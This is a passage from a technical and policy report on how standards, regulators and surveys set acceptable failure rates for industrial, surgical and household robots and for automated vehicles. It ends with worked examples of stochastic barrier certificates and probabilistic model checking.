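| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | e |
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | no level |

A light curtain at performance level d averages less than one dangerous failure per million hours, or 114 years of continuous use. The curtain stops the arm whatever the robot's learned model does, so if the curtain alone keeps people away from the arm, this limit holds without any proof about the model. But this only works where people and moving robots can be kept apart. A robot that hands someone a cup, for example, can't stop whenever a person comes within reach.

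The rates cover random hardware faults. As in aviation, engineers deal with software errors by following prescribed development methods. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, discusses how AI could be used in safety functions but assigns it no failure rate.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, made performance level d the default for a robot's safety functions. The 2025 edition sets requirements function by function, with lighter ones for small, slow and weak arms. It also incorporates an earlier specification's limits on contact with people. For example, a robot working beside a person may press on their chest with up to 140 newtons, but on their face with only 65. There is no corresponding limit on how often a robot may touch someone.

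ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. In the European Union, a manufacturer that follows a standard officially listed under the machinery rules is presumed to comply with the law. The EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, adds a requirement that an outside body assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. The manufacturer still does not have to show a particular injury rate.

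### Humanoids and household robots

Cutting the power makes most factory robots safe, but it makes a balancing humanoid fall over, possibly onto someone. ISO has been drafting a standard, 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. The existing standard for robots in the home is ISO 13482, which dates from 2014 and covers personal care robots. Neither sets a threshold θ for household humanoids, so a company that wanted to deploy one on the basis of a proven bound would have to choose its own threshold and persuade others to accept it.

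### Surgical robots

Medical device makers follow ISO 14971, which defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The standard gives no acceptable rate of harm. Manufacturers must set their own criteria for acceptable risk, reduce risks, and weigh the remaining risk against the medical benefit. The companion guide, ISO/TR 24971, gives example categories in which "improbable" means less than one in a million, but companies can define theirs differently.

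Under IEC 62304, developers decide how strictly to control medical software by assuming that it will fail and asking how much harm could follow. This avoids the need to measure very small probabilities. It also means that a proven failure rate for a learned model would be irrelevant to that decision.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared most surgical robots, including the da Vinci system in 2000, as substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. The comparison is with other surgical instruments, which makes sense while a surgeon works the controls. A robot that operated by itself would have no obvious predecessor and would probably need its own clinical evidence. For devices with learned software, the FDA can also approve a plan for future updates. The company may then make the planned changes without a new application, provided it carries out the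 tests in the plan. A stricter proposal by He and colleagues would require a new proof after every update.

### The European figure for driverless vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, contains the only number for learned driving software in these official texts. Each manufacturer defines its own criteria for acceptable residual risk, but a footnote suggests that, based on European accident data, 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation "could be considered" for bringing such vehicles to market. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that this leads to no unreasonable risk. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as a higher overall level of risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations.

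Unlike aviation's 10⁻⁹, the European limit covers all deaths together. A fleet of 20,000 robotaxis driving ten hours a day and operating exactly at the limit would kill about seven people a year. Because the limit is set per hour, faster vehicles must be safer per mile. A shuttle averaging 10 miles an hour would meet it at Strigini's rate for human drivers of one death per 100 million miles, while a car averaging 60 would have to be six times safer per mile.

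The JRC, the European Commission's research service, explains in voluntary guidance that the 10⁻⁷ figure comes from total road deaths in the EU, so it reflects all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Under the regulation, manufacturers should also consider data on careful drivers where such data exist, and the JRC acknowledges that the figure does not take those data into account. The JRC also suggests tightening the criteria over time, partly because the public is less tolerant of crashes by automated vehicles than of crashes by ordinary vehicles.

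According to the JRC, a manufacturer can estimate its residual risk in three ways. It can simulate many versions of each scenario and weight them by how often they occur, replay recorded trips with the current software, or split the failure into parts and test each part on real roads. For example, suppose a camera misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, a radar misses 1 in 10,000, and a collision happens only when both miss. If the misses are independent, they would coincide once in 10 million encounters. If heavy rain blinded both sensors, they would coincide far more often. The guidance describes combining the risks of all scenarios into one total, but it warns that adding them up can mislead, so a manufacturer has to justify its method.

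### Scenarios with a fixed pass mark

The EU regulation also sets requirements that have nothing to do with rates. In towns and on rural roads, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid any pedestrian who crosses in plain view at 5 km/h or less. If something hides the pedestrian until late, the vehicle must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated one must avoid a collision if the time left before impact exceeds

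v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2,

where v is the closing speed, β the maximum braking deceleration, ρ the reaction time and τ the time the brakes take to reach full force. The first term is the time needed to cancel the closing speed, halved because the vehicle covers less ground as it slows. With the regulation's values for ordinary passengers, a closing speed of 60 km/h gives 1.64 seconds. If passengers may be standing, the vehicle must brake more gently and the limit is 3.63 seconds. The duty applies only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in.

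The conditions that these requirements cover resemble He and colleagues' region Ω, where failures must never happen. The JRC places residual risk mainly in the unusual conditions that the requirements don't cover. However, a European authority uses a limited number of tests and the manufacturer's documents to check the requirements, and doesn't ask for proof.

Under the regulation, the risk that remains after the audit and these checks is acceptable for entry into service, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the vehicle's safety throughout its lifetime. An authority can therefore approve a vehicle without anyone having shown that it causes fewer than one death per ten million hours.

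*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March but did not change the footnote. The amendment made unlimited production possible for vehicles that park themselves, while other fully automated vehicles remain limited to 1,500 registrations a year for each type. A self-parking vehicle may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with anyone or anything in its path, including people who step out late. Such a strict rule is plausible at that speed. The authority sets the criteria for passing the tests.

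### Safety cases

The industry standard ISO 21448 explains how a manufacturer might organise its evidence about hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. The standard leaves the manufacturer to choose an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, which could be a human accident rate with a safety margin. The manufacturer then derives a validation target from the criterion, such as a number of test hours without a certain event.

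UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, is built around a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A claim that a car yields to pedestrians might rest on an argument that it always detects them early enough to brake. The evidence could include simulations, track tests and records of earlier driving. UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate, but it requires independent assessment and indicators that show when an assumption in the case no longer holds. A bound like the one He and colleagues propose could serve as evidence, but the assessor would still have to judge whether θ was low enough.

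### The UN rules on automated driving

Safety cases are moving from voluntary standards into law. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). At the same session, it approved a companion UN Regulation for countries that certify vehicles before sale.

The two texts share their technical content but differ in legal effect. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the UN Regulation is binding in countries that apply it, such as Japan, South Korea and EU members, and that they recognise one another's approvals. The global technical regulation is a template for a wider group of countries that includes the United States, China and Canada. Each country decides whether to write it into its own law.

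The UN Regulation was not yet in force in December 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News had expected it to enter into force within about a month of the June vote, but the United Nations (2026) did not receive the text for formal notification until 28 July. Governments then had six months from the notice to block it, so its final adoption could come in late January 2027 at the earliest.

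Under both texts, a manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does so with a safety case, made up of claims, arguments and evidence, and an audited process for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and trials on public roads. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its vehicles and report significant safety events. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance figure for vehicles to reach. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

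This leaves open how safe a competent and careful driver is. An amendment to the draft guidance, published by GlobalAutoRegs, treats this driver as a general yardstick. Manufacturers explain how they apply it, taking national differences into account, and no method counts as better than the others. One company might compare its cars with average crash statistics and another with a computer model of an attentive driver. If attentive drivers crashed half as often as the average, the second company would face a standard twice as strict. The forum is due to vote on the guidance in March, according to the timetable in GlobalAutoRegs, so assessors may have to start work before the text is agreed.

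This flexibility is useful because a fixed crash rate suitable for motorways would make little sense for a shuttle in a pedestrian zone, and regulators lack the data to set a separate rate for every service. But without an agreed number in the safety case, outsiders will find it harder to tell a strict assessor from a lenient one.

### Britain and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles. Under the Act, the principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads become safer overall. The Act does not specify an accident rate. In 2025 the government said it aimed to put the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027, but it still had to settle the principles, among other things.

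China has chosen a mandatory national standard for automated driving, which was going through the approval process in July 2026 (Huang, 2026, *US eyes looser robotaxi rules as China sets national standard*). It covers Level 3 systems, which can ask a human to take over, and Level 4 systems, which do not depend on a human within their operational domain. China's representative told a UN working party in January that the national rules build on the draft global regulation, with additional and more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs).

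### The United States and California

American car makers certify their own vehicles against federal equipment standards. Inside Global Tech reported in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. A robotaxi with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors can therefore satisfy federal law without any federal agency approving its driving software.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, needed federal permission because its vehicles have no steering wheel. Reason reported that on 30 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) granted Zoox a two-year exemption from federal safety standards for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. Zoox may charge for rides once it also has state and local approval. One of several legal grounds for such an exemption requires the applicant to show that its vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets the standards, but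 the law does not express this requirement as a crash rate.

Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety objected that there was "no data behind the promises", according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, added that most companies do not report how many miles their automated vehicles drive, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, replied that the agency acts quickly on unsafe behaviour through investigations and recalls. This approach relies on evidence gathered after deployment, which is hard to interpret without mileage.

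NHTSA has also begun a three-year project with an industry consortium to help create a national standard. Reason reports that developers would be able to certify their own compliance. A separate proposal to allow robotaxis without brake pedals was still pending at the end of July.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. An applicant for deployment must describe its testing and certify that, based on the results, it is satisfied that the vehicles are safe for public roads. A revision that the department proposed in April 2025 would add a safety case and a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for ordinary cars. Under the zero-failure rule, 50,000 miles without a failure would only put the failure rate below about one in 17,000 miles. The minimum can screen out a bad system, but 50,000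 miles is too few to establish anything about the rate of deaths.

### Where approval rests

The UN rules and the UK Act compare automated vehicles with a competent human driver, and the EU regulation compares them with manually driven vehicles in similar service. If driver assistance makes human driving safer, automated cars will have to improve to meet these standards, even if the law doesn't change. The aviation figure, by contrast, has not changed since Concorde. A safety case is central to UN approval and to UL 4600, and the EU's audit of a manufacturer's safety argument is similar to one.

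| Regime | Number | Unit | Evidence required | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US rules for large aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | catastrophic failures per flight hour, for each failure condition | failure analysis; development assurance for software | binding rule, with the number as guidance |
| SORA, for drones | 10⁻⁶ | deaths on the ground per flight hour | safety objectives at six levels | accepted method for EU authorisation |
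| IEC 61508 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵ | dangerous failures per hour of a safety function | hardware failure data; prescribed software methods | voluntary standard |
| ISO 13849-1 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ | dangerous failures per hour of a safety function | hardware failure data; prescribed software methods | voluntary standard |
| ISO 10218:2025 | performance levels and force limits | per safety function; newtons of contact force | risk assessment and tests | voluntary standard |
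| ISO 14971 and FDA review | none | manufacturer's own risk categories | risk file; usually comparison with an existing device | voluntary standard; mandatory FDA review |
| EU 2022/1426 | 10⁻⁷, indicative | deaths per hour of operation | safety argument, audit and scenario tests | binding regulation, with the number optional |
| ISO 21448 and UL 4600 | none | manufacturer's own criteria | validation targets; safety case | voluntary standards |
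| UN Regulation on automated driving | none | comparison with a competent and careful driver | safety case, audit, tests and monitoring | binding where applied; not yet in force |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | none | comparison with careful and competent drivers | to follow from the safety principles | Act passed; full scheme planned for 2027 |
| China's national standard | none in the UN draft it builds on | not applicable | UN approach with more detailed provisions | mandatory once in force; in approval in July 2026 |
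| California deployment permit | no failure rate | not applicable | test results and the company's certification | binding state rules |
| US federal exemption | no crash rate | on one ground, comparison with a compliant vehicle | company's application | needed only if a vehicle departs from equipment standards |

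## Surveys and policy models of acceptable risk

Most regulators leave the manufacturer to choose θ, or to argue that its machine is as safe as a good driver. He et al. take their figure for self-driving cars, 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", from a survey of what people said they would accept. They call it a crash rate, but it is the number of deaths per person per year.

### Principles for choosing a threshold

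The British principle "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) requires an operator to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose hospital porters pushing trolleys hit someone on 1 in 5,000 trips, and the robot that replaces them does so on 1 in 10,000. If a cheap sensor would halve the robot's rate, ALARP requires the hospital to fit it. French railway engineers use a different rule, that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces, and the robot meets this rule without the sensor.

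A positive risk balance means that a technology prevents more harm than it causes. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that a German transport ministry report proposed this criterion alongside other ethical limits, such as a ban on using personal characteristics to choose victims in an unavoidable crash. Companies have mostly promoted this criterion without the other limits.

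Both comparisons depend on the baseline. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman points out that a new robotaxi driving slowly on good roads will look safe compared with a human average that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars. He adds that robotaxis as safe as ordinary cars could still increase deaths if they drew passengers away from buses and trains, which are much safer.

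### The survey behind 5 × 10⁻⁷

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) analysed answers from 499 residents of Tianjin, China. Insurance Journal (2018) describes the respondents as a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach. The researchers randomly assigned each person to answer about either human-driven or self-driving cars. Respondents rated a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The researchers counted the last two answers as acceptance, fitted a curve relating acceptance to the logarithm of the risk, and used it to estimate the risk that half the respondents would accept.

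Liu, Wang and Vincent reanalysed the data in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers* and put that risk at 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per person per year for self-driving cars and 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ for human-driven ones. Across acceptance rates from 30% to 80%, people wanted self-driving cars to be on average 4.7 times as safe as human-driven ones.

The figure that He and colleagues quote therefore means one road death a year for every two million people. In the United States, with about 340 million people, that would be 170 deaths a year instead of roughly 40,000. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so the rate would be one death per 19 billion miles. The figure excludes crashes that kill nobody. A regulator also can't apply it directly to one company's fleet, because the researchers told respondents to imagine self-driving vehicles providing everyone's daily transport.

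Confusing the units can reverse a comparison. If cars drove for one hour a day per person, the European Commission's indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour would allow about 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year, some 70 times the survey figure of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Without the units, the European limit looks five times stricter than the survey figure.

The absolute number is also open to doubt. Half the respondents would accept human driving only if its death rate were about a ninetieth of the World Health Organization's estimate for China, yet people in China use the roads every day. Liu, Wang and Vincent analysed answers to similar questions in South Korea and found that half the respondents there would accept a risk of 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ from self-driving cars, more than four times the Chinese figure.

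The ratio between the two kinds of car replicated better. For deaths it was 5.5 in South Korea, although for injuries in China it was only 2.4. In a follow-up, 120 Koreans imagined a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average driver. They found its risk about as acceptable as that of an average human-driven taxi (4.61 against 4.62 on a ten-point scale) but still found it more frightening. Liu, Wang and Vincent suggest treating a self-driving car as unacceptable if it is no safer than human drivers, tolerable from about four to five times as safe, and broadly acceptable at dozens to hundreds of times as safe as current traffic. They do not intend these bands for immediate use in regulation, and neither sample was representative.

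### Why people demand more of machines

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, tested two explanations for why people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. One is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does as well as a person. The other is that most people think they drive better than average, so a car slightly safer than the average driver seems to them less safe than their own driving.

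In one study, 1,745 Americans said what minimum level of safety they would require before riding in either a self-driving car or a car with a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that avoided 10% of the average driver's accidents. The median respondent believed that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who rated their own driving more highly required the car to be safer.

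Some of this demand could be reasonable. If a tenth of drivers caused half of all crashes, the other drivers would average 44% fewer crashes each than the overall mean. A car 10% safer than the mean would crash 62% more often than those drivers. The second study avoided this problem by asking for percentile ranks, since only half of drivers can be above the median. The median respondent still claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers.

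The third study, by Shariff and colleagues, casts doubt on overconfidence as the main cause. They told half of 1,925 online participants that people tend to overrate themselves. On average, those participants lowered their own rating from about the 73rd percentile to the 61st and demanded less of human drivers, but their demands on self-driving cars did not measurably change. In the experiments by Liu, Wang and Vincent, people told that a human and a machine were equally safe still trusted the machine less, and this lower trust statistically accounted for their lower acceptance of its risk. A proven bound might therefore persuade few people unless they also trust whoever proved it.

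Shariff and colleagues add that people react badly when a safety device itself causes harm. In an earlier experiment they cite, participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working over one with a 1% chance of not working but a 0.01% chance of causing harm.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys measure comfort and trust, which are hard to convert into a threshold. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers' trust in self-driving technology had fallen since 2019, while their trust in driver assistance had risen. In 2025, 80.6% were very or extremely concerned that a fully self-driving car would malfunction. In a YouGov poll of 1,002 American adults that August, 78% said they would choose a taxi with a human driver if cost and convenience were equal. A British YouGov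 poll two months later found that 85% would. hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream* reports an American survey in which 32% would choose a human driver even if robotaxis were cheaper and guaranteed to be safe, so no value of θ would be low enough for them.

In a survey of 8,567 people by the TBD National Center, a transport research centre at the University of Texas, nearly 72% of those who had ridden in a self-driving car said they would feel comfortable riding in one alone, compared with 21% of those who had not. Some of that gap must exist because people who were already comfortable are more likely to take a ride.

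*Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* found the public more open to semi-autonomous surgical robots than to fully autonomous ones, mainly because of concerns about safety and reliability. In a study in the United Arab Emirates, *Public Perceptions and Determinants of Preference for Robotic-Assisted Surgery*, about a third of respondents thought robotic surgery was safe, but only a minority understood that a surgeon controls the robot. Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* reports that people are generally open to home-care robots if they see them as good for society. The survey's 4,890 participants included older people, caregivers and robot developers, according to *Robots gain guarded acceptance in elderly care if safety and trust align* (Seibo, 2025). A company choosing θ for a household or surgical robot would learn from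 these results what people worry about, but not what failure rate they would accept.

### Releasing early or waiting

Surveys of what risks people would accept do not account for the deaths that occur while deployment is delayed. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compares American road deaths under two policies: allowing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, or waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions tested, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

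RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of the 500 futures that Kalra and Groves examined.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety on release | 10% better than humans | nearly perfect |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | 2040 |
| Cars cover 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

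The first, mediocre cars would save few of those lives. If they did 5% of all driving and were 10% safer, they would save about 200 of the 40,000 people who die on American roads each year. If later cars did 80% of all driving and were 90% safer, they would save 28,800. The case for early release therefore depends on the assumption that putting cars on the road makes them improve and spread sooner.

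*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) does not predict its inputs but leaves them to the user. They include how much driving would grow without automation, how much ordinary cars will improve, how quickly automated cars will spread, how they will affect the amount people travel, and whether owners can upgrade older ones. Waiting to deploy automated cars came close to saving as many lives as deploying them earlier only when the cars improved quickly without wide deployment, which Kalra and Groves considered implausible. He and colleagues are trying to make such improvement possible by training machines on simulated rare failures. If they succeed, waiting will lead to fewer additional deaths than the 2017 results suggest.

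Critics questioned the forecasts and whether the public would accept the cars. Russ Martin of the Governors Highway Safety Association called the analysis "deeply speculative", partly because there was no agreed way to compare automated cars with human drivers (Mozes, 2017, *Getting self-driving cars on the road soon might save lives*). Liu, Wang and Vincent argue that crashes by barely safer cars could frighten people away. Shariff and colleagues' 11% figure also casts doubt on rapid adoption of such cars, although people may behave differently once the cars are available. Kalra accepted much of this criticism, saying that a backlash could halt the industry and that the right policy probably lies between the two extremes. RAND disclosed that her spouse was president of a company developing automated vehicles and stated that this had not influenced the work.

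A regulator who wanted to release cars once they were 10% safer would need to know that they had reached that level. Kalra and Paddock found in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating reliability can take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. At Strigini's reference rate of one death per 100 million miles, a company whose cars were 10% safer would need to drive them roughly 24 billion miles to show with 95% confidence that they were safer at all, and they would kill about 220 people over that distance. The policy that saves the most lives in the model therefore depends on a threshold that nobody could verify before release.

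### Who bears the remaining risk

Total road deaths can fall while deaths in one group rise. In one of Koopman's thought experiments, robotaxi riders face no risk, but the risk to pedestrians triples. Human drivers killed 7,522 American pedestrians in 2022, so pedestrian deaths would rise to 22,566. If those were the only road deaths left, the total would still fall by 44%. In another of his thought experiments, total deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child hit in a school crossing by a speeding car that ran a red light. Koopman doubts that the public would regard this as 30,000 lives saved.

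These cases are deliberately extreme, and real evidence of such shifts is harder to interpret. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. But the district also has one of the highest numbers of emergency calls in the country, so robotaxis would meet more fire engines there even if they drove equally well everywhere. The people outside the car are also not always the most opposed. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than drivers did.

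*Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends taking the distribution of risk into account when setting a target. Koopman goes further and makes "no substantive increase" in risk to any identifiable group of road users a separate condition, which a better average cannot offset. In the terms of He and colleagues, if each failure harms one person, the residual risk R is a sum over groups of victims,

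R = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ,

and Koopman's condition adds a limit for each group, Rᵢ < θᵢ, to the overall bound R < θ. He accepts that this may at first save somewhat fewer lives. Someone must also decide which groups to protect separately, because with enough small groups almost any car will look worse for one of them by chance.

### What separate bounds cost in evidence

If a group suffers a share s of all deaths, showing that vehicles are safe for that group takes 1/s times as many miles as showing it for everyone, because deaths in the group are rarer by that factor. The table applies the zero-failure rule at 95% confidence, uses Strigini's rate as the human baseline, and assumes that a small group, such as wheelchair users, accounts for 1% of deaths. The last column uses Waymo's California driving rate in the third quarter of 2026, about 133 million miles a year.

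| Deaths counted | Share of all deaths | Human baseline | Miles needed without such a death | Years at Waymo's mileage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 1 per 100 million miles | 300 million | 2.3 |
| Pedestrians | 19% | 1 per 530 million miles | 1.6 billion | 12 |
| A small group | 1% | 1 per 10 billion miles | 30 billion | 225 |

The same miles count towards every row, so the smallest group determines the total miles needed. The pedestrian test would be shorter in a city, where pedestrians make up a larger share of deaths. Each test needs only 95% confidence even though a car must pass all of them, because a car too dangerous for any one group has at most a 5% chance of passing that group's test. But a car that killed members of a group half as often as human drivers do would have only a 22% chance of passing that group's test. A fleet with half the human death rate would kill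 about 150 people in the 30 billion miles needed for the smallest group.

Testers can stage encounters to measure harms that are less severe and more frequent. Suppose a hospital wants to show that its robot touches a wheelchair user on fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips past one. If the robot passes a wheelchair user on 2% of its trips, it would need 150,000 ordinary trips to reach the required 3,000 encounters. The hospital could instead stage those 3,000 encounters with volunteers in wheelchairs, provided that the volunteers moved as real patients and visitors do. Staging doesn't work for road deaths, because even among encounters with pedestrians, fatal ones are far too rare to show up on a test track.

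## Bounds proved from mathematical models

Engineers can use a model to bound the probability of an event too rare to observe. The model may be a set of equations that give a machine's next state from its current state and random noise, or a list of states with the probability of moving from each one to every other. If the model is right, a bound proved from it is certain and needs no confidence level, because the proof does not rely on sampling.

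### Barrier certificates

Suppose the hospital robot is passing a visitor in a corridor, and the state is simply the gap between them. A stochastic barrier certificate is a function B that gives each state a danger score and has three properties:

- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected value of B after the next step is no higher than its present value.

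The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most B(x₀), the score of the starting state. A quantity that does not increase on average is a supermartingale, and *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) builds on this property.

A gambler's money shows why this works. Someone who starts with £1, plays only fair or unfavourable games and never borrows has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching £100. If the chance were 2%, the gambler who stopped on reaching £100 would finish with at least £2 on average, which is impossible without favourable games. In the same way, if we stop the clock when the robot first becomes unsafe,

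P(unsafe) × 1 ≤ E[B when the clock stops] ≤ B(x₀).

For a numerical example, let the robot start 50 centimetres from the visitor. At each step the gap grows by 10 centimetres with probability 0.8, because the robot steers away, and shrinks by 10 centimetres with probability 0.2, because the visitor drifts towards it. Let k be the gap in units of 10 centimetres, so that contact means k = 0, and try B(k) = (1/4)^k. This is never negative and equals 1 at contact. Its expected value after one step is

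0.8 × (1/4)^(k+1) + 0.2 × (1/4)^(k−1) = (0.2 + 0.8) × (1/4)^k = (1/4)^k,

so it does not rise on average. At the start k is 5 and B is 1/1,024. The robot therefore touches the visitor in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters, however long each one lasts. A test would need 2,995 encounters without contact to support the same limit at 95% confidence.

Many machines have no useful certificate of this kind, because noise will push them out of the safe region if they run for long enough. For these machines, engineers let the expected score rise by up to β per step and limit the claim to N steps. The probability of failure is then at most B(x₀) + βN, where B(x₀) is the starting score. *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) applies this to a system with two state variables over 50 steps. A certificate made of 81 pieces had a starting score of 0.09 and a β of 0.0042, so the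 bound was 0.09 + 50 × 0.0042 = 0.30. With 100 pieces, the bound fell to 0.02. Using 400 pieces took eight times as long and did not lower the bound further.

### Searching for a certificate

Finding B is the hard part. A common method starts with a polynomial whose coefficients are unknown. Each condition on B requires some expression to be nonnegative, so a solver looks for coefficients that make each expression a sum of squares, which is never negative. The number of terms grows quickly with the number of state variables, from 45 in two variables to 12,870 in eight for a polynomial of degree 8. *Scalable Synthesis of Time-Varying Stochastic Control Certificates via Sequential Optimization* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) estimates that the worst-case computing time grows with the cube of the number of terms, so going from two variables to eight could multiply that time by about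 23 million.

A single function that must work at every time step also tends to give a loose bound. *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) reports better bounds on every benchmark from using a separate function for each step. Solving for all of these functions at once takes a lot of memory, so Mazouz and colleagues find them one after another. They tested this on a model of an aircraft with three state variables, which had 20 steps to reach a target without entering an unsafe state. With a single polynomial, they could prove only that the probability of success was at least 8.6%. Using separate polynomials raised this bound to 95.6% and took just over 11 minutes.

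### Neural networks as certificates

A certificate can also be a neural network, which can take more complicated shapes than a polynomial. In one example in *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023), adding neurons brought the bound closer to the true probability. However, it is difficult to prove that a trained network has the properties of a certificate at every one of infinitely many states.

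Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train one network to control the machine and another to serve as its certificate. Their program repeats three steps:

1. A learner trains the certificate at sampled states, penalising it wherever it breaks a required inequality, and adjusts the controller too.
2. A verifier divides the state space into small cells. It checks the inequalities in each cell with a margin large enough to cover every point in it.
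3. Where a check fails, the verifier either divides the cell more finely or returns it to the learner as a counterexample.

The program stops when every cell passes. The guarantee comes entirely from the verifier, so poor training cannot produce a false proof, though it can waste time.

The margin depends on how steeply the networks' outputs can change between neighbouring states. Computing a neural network's exact maximum steepness is intractable, so the verifier uses an upper estimate, and a loose estimate forces it to use tiny cells. High safety targets make this worse because the score must span a wider range. Badings and colleagues scale the score so that it starts at 1 or less, and it must reach a million in unsafe states to prove 99.9999% safety. They therefore train the network on the logarithm of the score, which only has to rise from 0 to about 14.

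With this change, they proved 99.9999% on all four of their test problems with two state variables, in three minutes or less on average. They proved the same figure on one problem with three variables in under eight minutes, but only 99.99% on another. With four variables, they proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in only five of ten runs. Halving the width of every cell multiplies the number of cells by 4 with two variables and by 256 with eight. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (2022) reduces the work by computing limits on the network's output over a whole region and splitting the region only where needed. Badings and colleagues note that this approach also scales poorly with the number of variables, and that the logic solvers some other researchers use cannot handle large networks.

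The controllers in these experiments are also small, with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, and they receive the exact state of the system. A household robot has to work out where people are from camera images, so a proof about the whole robot would also have to cover its vision network on every image its camera could capture in a kitchen.

### Probabilistic model checking

When a system has a finite number of states, a computer can calculate the probability of failure directly. Suppose that each second the robot is clear of the visitor, near the visitor or in contact. From "clear" it moves to "near" with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays clear. From "near" it returns to "clear" with probability 0.9, stays near with probability 0.09 and makes contact with probability 0.01. The model checker works backwards from contact:

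| Time allowed | Probability of contact from "near" | Probability of contact from "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.01 | 0 |
| 2 seconds | 0.09 × 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.0109 | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 |
| 3 seconds | about 0.0111 | 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.0109 = 0.000208 |

A robot that starts clear therefore has about a 1 in 4,800 chance of touching the visitor within three seconds. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) introduces 19 tools for analysing probabilistic models.

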